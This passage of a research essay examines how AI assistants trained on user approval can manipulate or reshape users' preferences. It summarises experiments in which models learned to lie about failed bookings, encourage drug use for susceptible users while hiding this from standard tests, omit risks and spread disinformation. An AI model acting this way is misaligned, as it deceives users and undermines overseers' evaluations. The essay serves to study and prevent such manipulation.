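Following her initial preferences leads to the result most people would want here, but only because she started out even-handed. If she had started out partisan, the assistant would keep her partisan under the same rule, and pull her back if she began to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Following initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI assistant could give him the encouragement he needs. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but an AI that followed his initial wishes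 would keep encouraging him.

The numbers alone aren't enough to decide which preferences deserve priority. Suppose the slanted briefing were piano practice, which a child rates 2 at first and 9 once she can play. The table would be identical, but most parents would be pleased that her preferences had changed.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person considers at least as good as the AI doing nothing, and in Bob's case no action meets that condition.

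They also match existing training methods to these objectives, with some simplification. Recommender systems that learn from clicks count the preferences people have when they click. Standard chatbot training, in which people compare replies after reading them, is closest to using final preferences, since a reply can win by changing the reader's mind about what a good reply is.

Training over shorter periods sometimes helps. In the briefing example, an AI trained to optimize only the next two days would stay balanced. Carroll and colleagues prove that longer periods can favor influence in simple cases where one action changes the person permanently. Influencing her becomes the best policy over a long enough period if her average rating afterwards is higher than any average the AI could have earned without changing her. But short periods can also hide the costs of influence. Clickbait raises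 clicks today but disappoints people later, so only training over a longer period discourages it.

These results show which policy would be best under a given objective. They leave open whether real training finds such a policy and whether people's preferences can be moved far enough to make changing them worthwhile.

### Experiments with simulated users

The best-known test is Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models. It started out behaving well in nearly all the situations they tested, but within a few rounds of training it had learned to do the following:

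- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users wanted to go back to drugs or violence, it encouraged them.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the negative consequences.

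The last of these matters most for one-sided exposure, because training on approval alone produced misleading omissions that nobody had asked for.

In another version, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so an average over all users can miss influence on a few.

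The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to subtly steering people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

The experiment tested only part of Carroll and colleagues' theory, because the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. The model mostly exploited what its simulated users already liked and did not gradually change what they wanted. It came closest to changing them in the advice task, where users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and then gave higher ratings, a set-up that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase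 significantly compared with the short version.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Disinformation rose even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. Competition for an audience can therefore push models towards falsehood as well as omission, at least when the audience is simulated.

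### Training on real people's ratings

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it first liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

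This is good evidence that approval ratings from real users can make a deployed model more sycophantic, though OpenAI could not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. But it does not show that the model changed what users wanted. The quick public complaints suggest that many people's standards had not changed.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would probably reduce flattery that people soon tire of. But in the briefing example, the woman's satisfaction over the week is highest if the assistant makes her partisan. Long-term satisfaction is therefore a safe training target only if the assistant can't change what satisfies the user.

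More recent work finds that human ratings favour agreement less than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. The collections differed most when users made moral claims that the researchers' AI grader judged invalid. On these claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while annotators recruited from five countries for research on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of training on approval therefore depends partly on who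 gives the ratings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two other sources of sycophancy:

- Companies increasingly use an AI judge to score replies during training. Telling the judge to value qualities such as empathy and social harmony raised inappropriate agreement in a small model by about 3 points, compared with telling it to give them little weight. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values pushed in both directions.
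- Putting a profile of the user in front of her question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models. This needs no further training, so an assistant with a memory could become more sycophantic even if its developer ignored users' ratings.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer and then scores replies for training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to confirm a dubious belief or take over a personal decision, and had the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. The replies it chose were about as likely to have these faults as replies picked at random. This is better than expected from Claude users' thumbs-up ratings, but training on these scores would do little to correct the faults. The AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect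 in either direction.

### The gap between simulated users and people

Training can reshape users in the way Carroll and colleagues model only if training on approval changes the AI's behaviour, the new behaviour changes what people want, and the changed people give higher ratings, which lead training to reinforce that behaviour.

The experiments with simulated users support the first step, as does the GPT-4o update. There is a little evidence for the second. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sycophantic AI slightly weakened people's preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than from the AI. Nobody has demonstrated the third step in people. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which agreeable replies lead a user to share more secrets that an AI could then exploit, but acknowledges that existing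 studies do not establish the whole loop.

A simulated user can't fill this gap because it is a language model with instructions about what to like, and its preferences change only as much as its instructions or training allow. A company could simulate a user who becomes a partisan after ten slanted briefings, but that would not show whether any real person would. Even over short conversations, simulated users can be poor substitutes for people. *MIMESIS* (2026) found that ordinary language models playing users substantially distort how difficult the conversations are. AI agents trained with the paper's more realistic simulator did better with user models they had not encountered before, but those users were also simulated.

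Training methods are moving closer to the conditions of the theory. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximise a simulated user's average rating over a whole conversation, though this is still much shorter than a year. A reply can therefore earn reward by improving how the user rates the next reply.

A direct test would need real people. A company could train one version of its assistant on users' ratings over several months and another without them, randomly assign users to the versions, and ask both users and outside raters to judge the answers. If users of the first version grew happier with answers that outside raters scored no higher, those users' standards would probably have shifted. The test would be ethically problematic because it would deliberately expose people to the suspected harm.

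### When changing someone's values is legitimate

An AI that left everyone's values exactly as it found them would not be ideal either. People go to therapy to stop wanting things that hurt them, and schools try to make children care about fairness. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a mathematical study from Google DeepMind, examine what happens if a personal assistant is too faithful to its user's past. In their model, the assistant estimates the user's values from her history and pulls her towards that estimate:

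pull on the user = α × (assistant's estimate − her current values)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence. Each month, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its estimate of her values and her current values. If her values move steadily by one point a month and λ is 0.1, the estimate settles 10 points, or 10 months, behind them. With an α of 0.05, the assistant pulls her back by 5% of that gap, or half a point a month. Without that pull, her values would move 1.5 points a month, so the assistant cancels a third of the change. The model uses no data from people, and the numbers chosen for α and λ are illustrative, but it shows how an assistant could hold back a change of values without favouring any side.

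Tomašev and colleagues cite two philosophers on why freezing preferences is a mistake. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change what people care about in ways they can't assess beforehand. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values will change should give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. His proposal does not settle how much weight to give future values that an AI has produced.

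Four tests are often used to separate legitimate influence from the rest.

| Test | Adult in therapy | Child at school | The woman with a slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did she consent? | Yes | Her parents and the state did | Only to receiving news |
| Does she know the aim? | Usually | The curriculum is public | No |
| Can she go back? | Partly | Hardly | Perhaps, with other sources |
| Would she approve on reflection? | Usually | Usually, as an adult | Perhaps, unless she learns what it left out |

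Consent works well when a therapy client asks for help with a particular fear, but less well when the user can't foresee the change. Accepting an app's terms of service is hardly agreeing to have one's political views changed. Disclosure is easier to check, and it would have immediately exposed Kalla's stealth chatbot. But the autocomplete experiments found that telling people about a bias doesn't reliably protect them from it.

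Reversibility is a poor test of whether a change is good, because some good changes, such as learning to read, can't be undone. It is more useful as a safeguard when nobody is sure whether a change is good. An assistant that slants the news but leaves its user's friendships and other sources of information intact does less lasting damage than one that replaces them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly propose that the less certain an AI is about what a person really wants, the more it should preserve her future options.

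Approval on reflection can fail in the same way as judging by final preferences, because the partisan reader approves of having become partisan. The test is much better if the person first receives the information that the influence withheld. Someone could show the woman the price figures her assistant left out, explain how it chose its stories, and ask her again what she thinks of the government. If she keeps her new opinion, the omission probably doesn't explain it.

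This repair works less well for values. No missing statistic would show the woman that she was wrong to put security above independence. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a value judgement should be authentic, meaning true to what the person cares about. In their example, someone knows that a forest is ecologically important but, under unnoticed pressure from an AI, comes to think that economic needs should come first. Authenticity is hard to test, because a person who really changed her mind about forests might give the same answers.

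For one-sided news, disclosure and informed reflection seem the most useful pair. The woman's assistant fails the first, and researchers could measure the second.

### Bounded influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far an AI may move people, whatever the direction. They compare people's preferences under the AI with their preferences under a baseline, for instance a plainer assistant or none at all:

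gap at time t = distance between average preferences with the AI and with the baseline

The proposal limits how far people may be from the baseline at any one time, and also limits the sum of these gaps over the whole period. It describes the first as a limit on the speed of change, but as written, that limit would allow a sudden shift that stayed just under it.

Suppose a slanted assistant moves its users 0.2 points a week on a 100-point scale of support for the government, while a balanced one does not move them. If the largest permitted gap between the two groups is 5 points, the slanted assistant reaches it in week 25. A weaker slant whose effect levelled off at 2 points would never reach that limit, but it would reach a limit of 100 on the sum of the weekly gaps after about 50 weeks.

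This limit suits slow, one-sided selection of information better than the other proposals, because it measures the effect on people and doesn't depend on any single statement being false. It would also detect a slant that nobody intended. But a developer would first have to solve three problems.

The first question is which baseline to use. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an AI tutor may be a human tutor, since education is supposed to change people. For a news assistant, the baseline could be no assistant, a public broadcaster or a balanced version of the same product, and each would give a different gap. They also admit that comparing against no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

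Averaging across users is another problem because opposite shifts can cancel out. An assistant that agrees with everyone might push half its users 5 points to the left and the other half 5 points to the right, leaving an average gap of zero. Measuring the gap separately for people who started on each side would help reveal these shifts.

The last problem is sample size. A company using the simple comparison from the railway example would need about 8,500 people in each group to measure a gap to within 0.03 SD. That is more than twice as many people as in Kalla's entire trial, but a small number for a company with millions of users.

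Kanwal and Tran propose another limit that would apply even more directly to the woman. Under it, the AI must not increase, on average, the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. An assistant that reports only good economic news would break this rule if its users came to overestimate the economy, even if everything it said was true. Testing this requires only a quiz with known answers. However, the rule covers facts alone, so it would not stop an assistant from presenting moral arguments for just one side.

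### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

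Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text also covers distortion that the system causes without anyone intending it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising the European Commission's guidelines, adds that the ban does not require any human to have intended to deceive. The guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, which may appeal to reason and emotion but must explain the system's objectives and how it works. An undisclosed policy of slanting the news would not qualify.

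Even so, the ban would probably not cover most slow, one-sided selection. A company could argue that choosing among true stories is ordinary editing of the kind every newspaper does. The woman would also struggle to show that the selection changed a decision she made, because a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation changes few people's decisions, and nobody can tell which people were affected. The largest obstacle is the harm threshold. The Act's recitals mainly refer to serious damage to health or finances, and a vote for a lawful party is neither. DLA Piper reports that systems unlikely to cause significant harm are in principle outside the ban.

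The outcome might differ if an assistant selected true facts to sell a ruinous investment. The technique would be the same, but there would be an identifiable decision and a measurable loss.

### Developers' own rules

The leading developers' written rules address one-sided information more directly than the law does. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering, alongside psychological manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats it as deception to create a false impression through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also says Claude should be even-handed on political subjects by default.

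The woman's assistant would break both sets of rules if it deliberately slanted her news. But a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI admits that its release process had no test for sycophancy. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, standard GPT-4o argued effectively for conspiracy theories when told to. The rules also bind only the companies that adopt them, and anyone can modify an open model.

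One weakness of rules about political balance is that they apply most clearly when a user asks a contested question, such as whether abortion should be legal. Last month's hiring figures are not a contested topic, so when the woman asks what happened yesterday, an assistant that reports them accurately breaks no obvious rule, even if it slants the news by choosing which mornings to mention them.

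Checking answers one at a time would miss selective reporting. Suppose that economic news is good on 50 of 100 mornings and bad on the other 50, and the assistant reports 45 of the good items and 5 of the bad ones. A fact-checker would find no errors in those 50 reports. An auditor with the full list of economic releases would see that the assistant had covered 90% of the good news and 10% of the bad.
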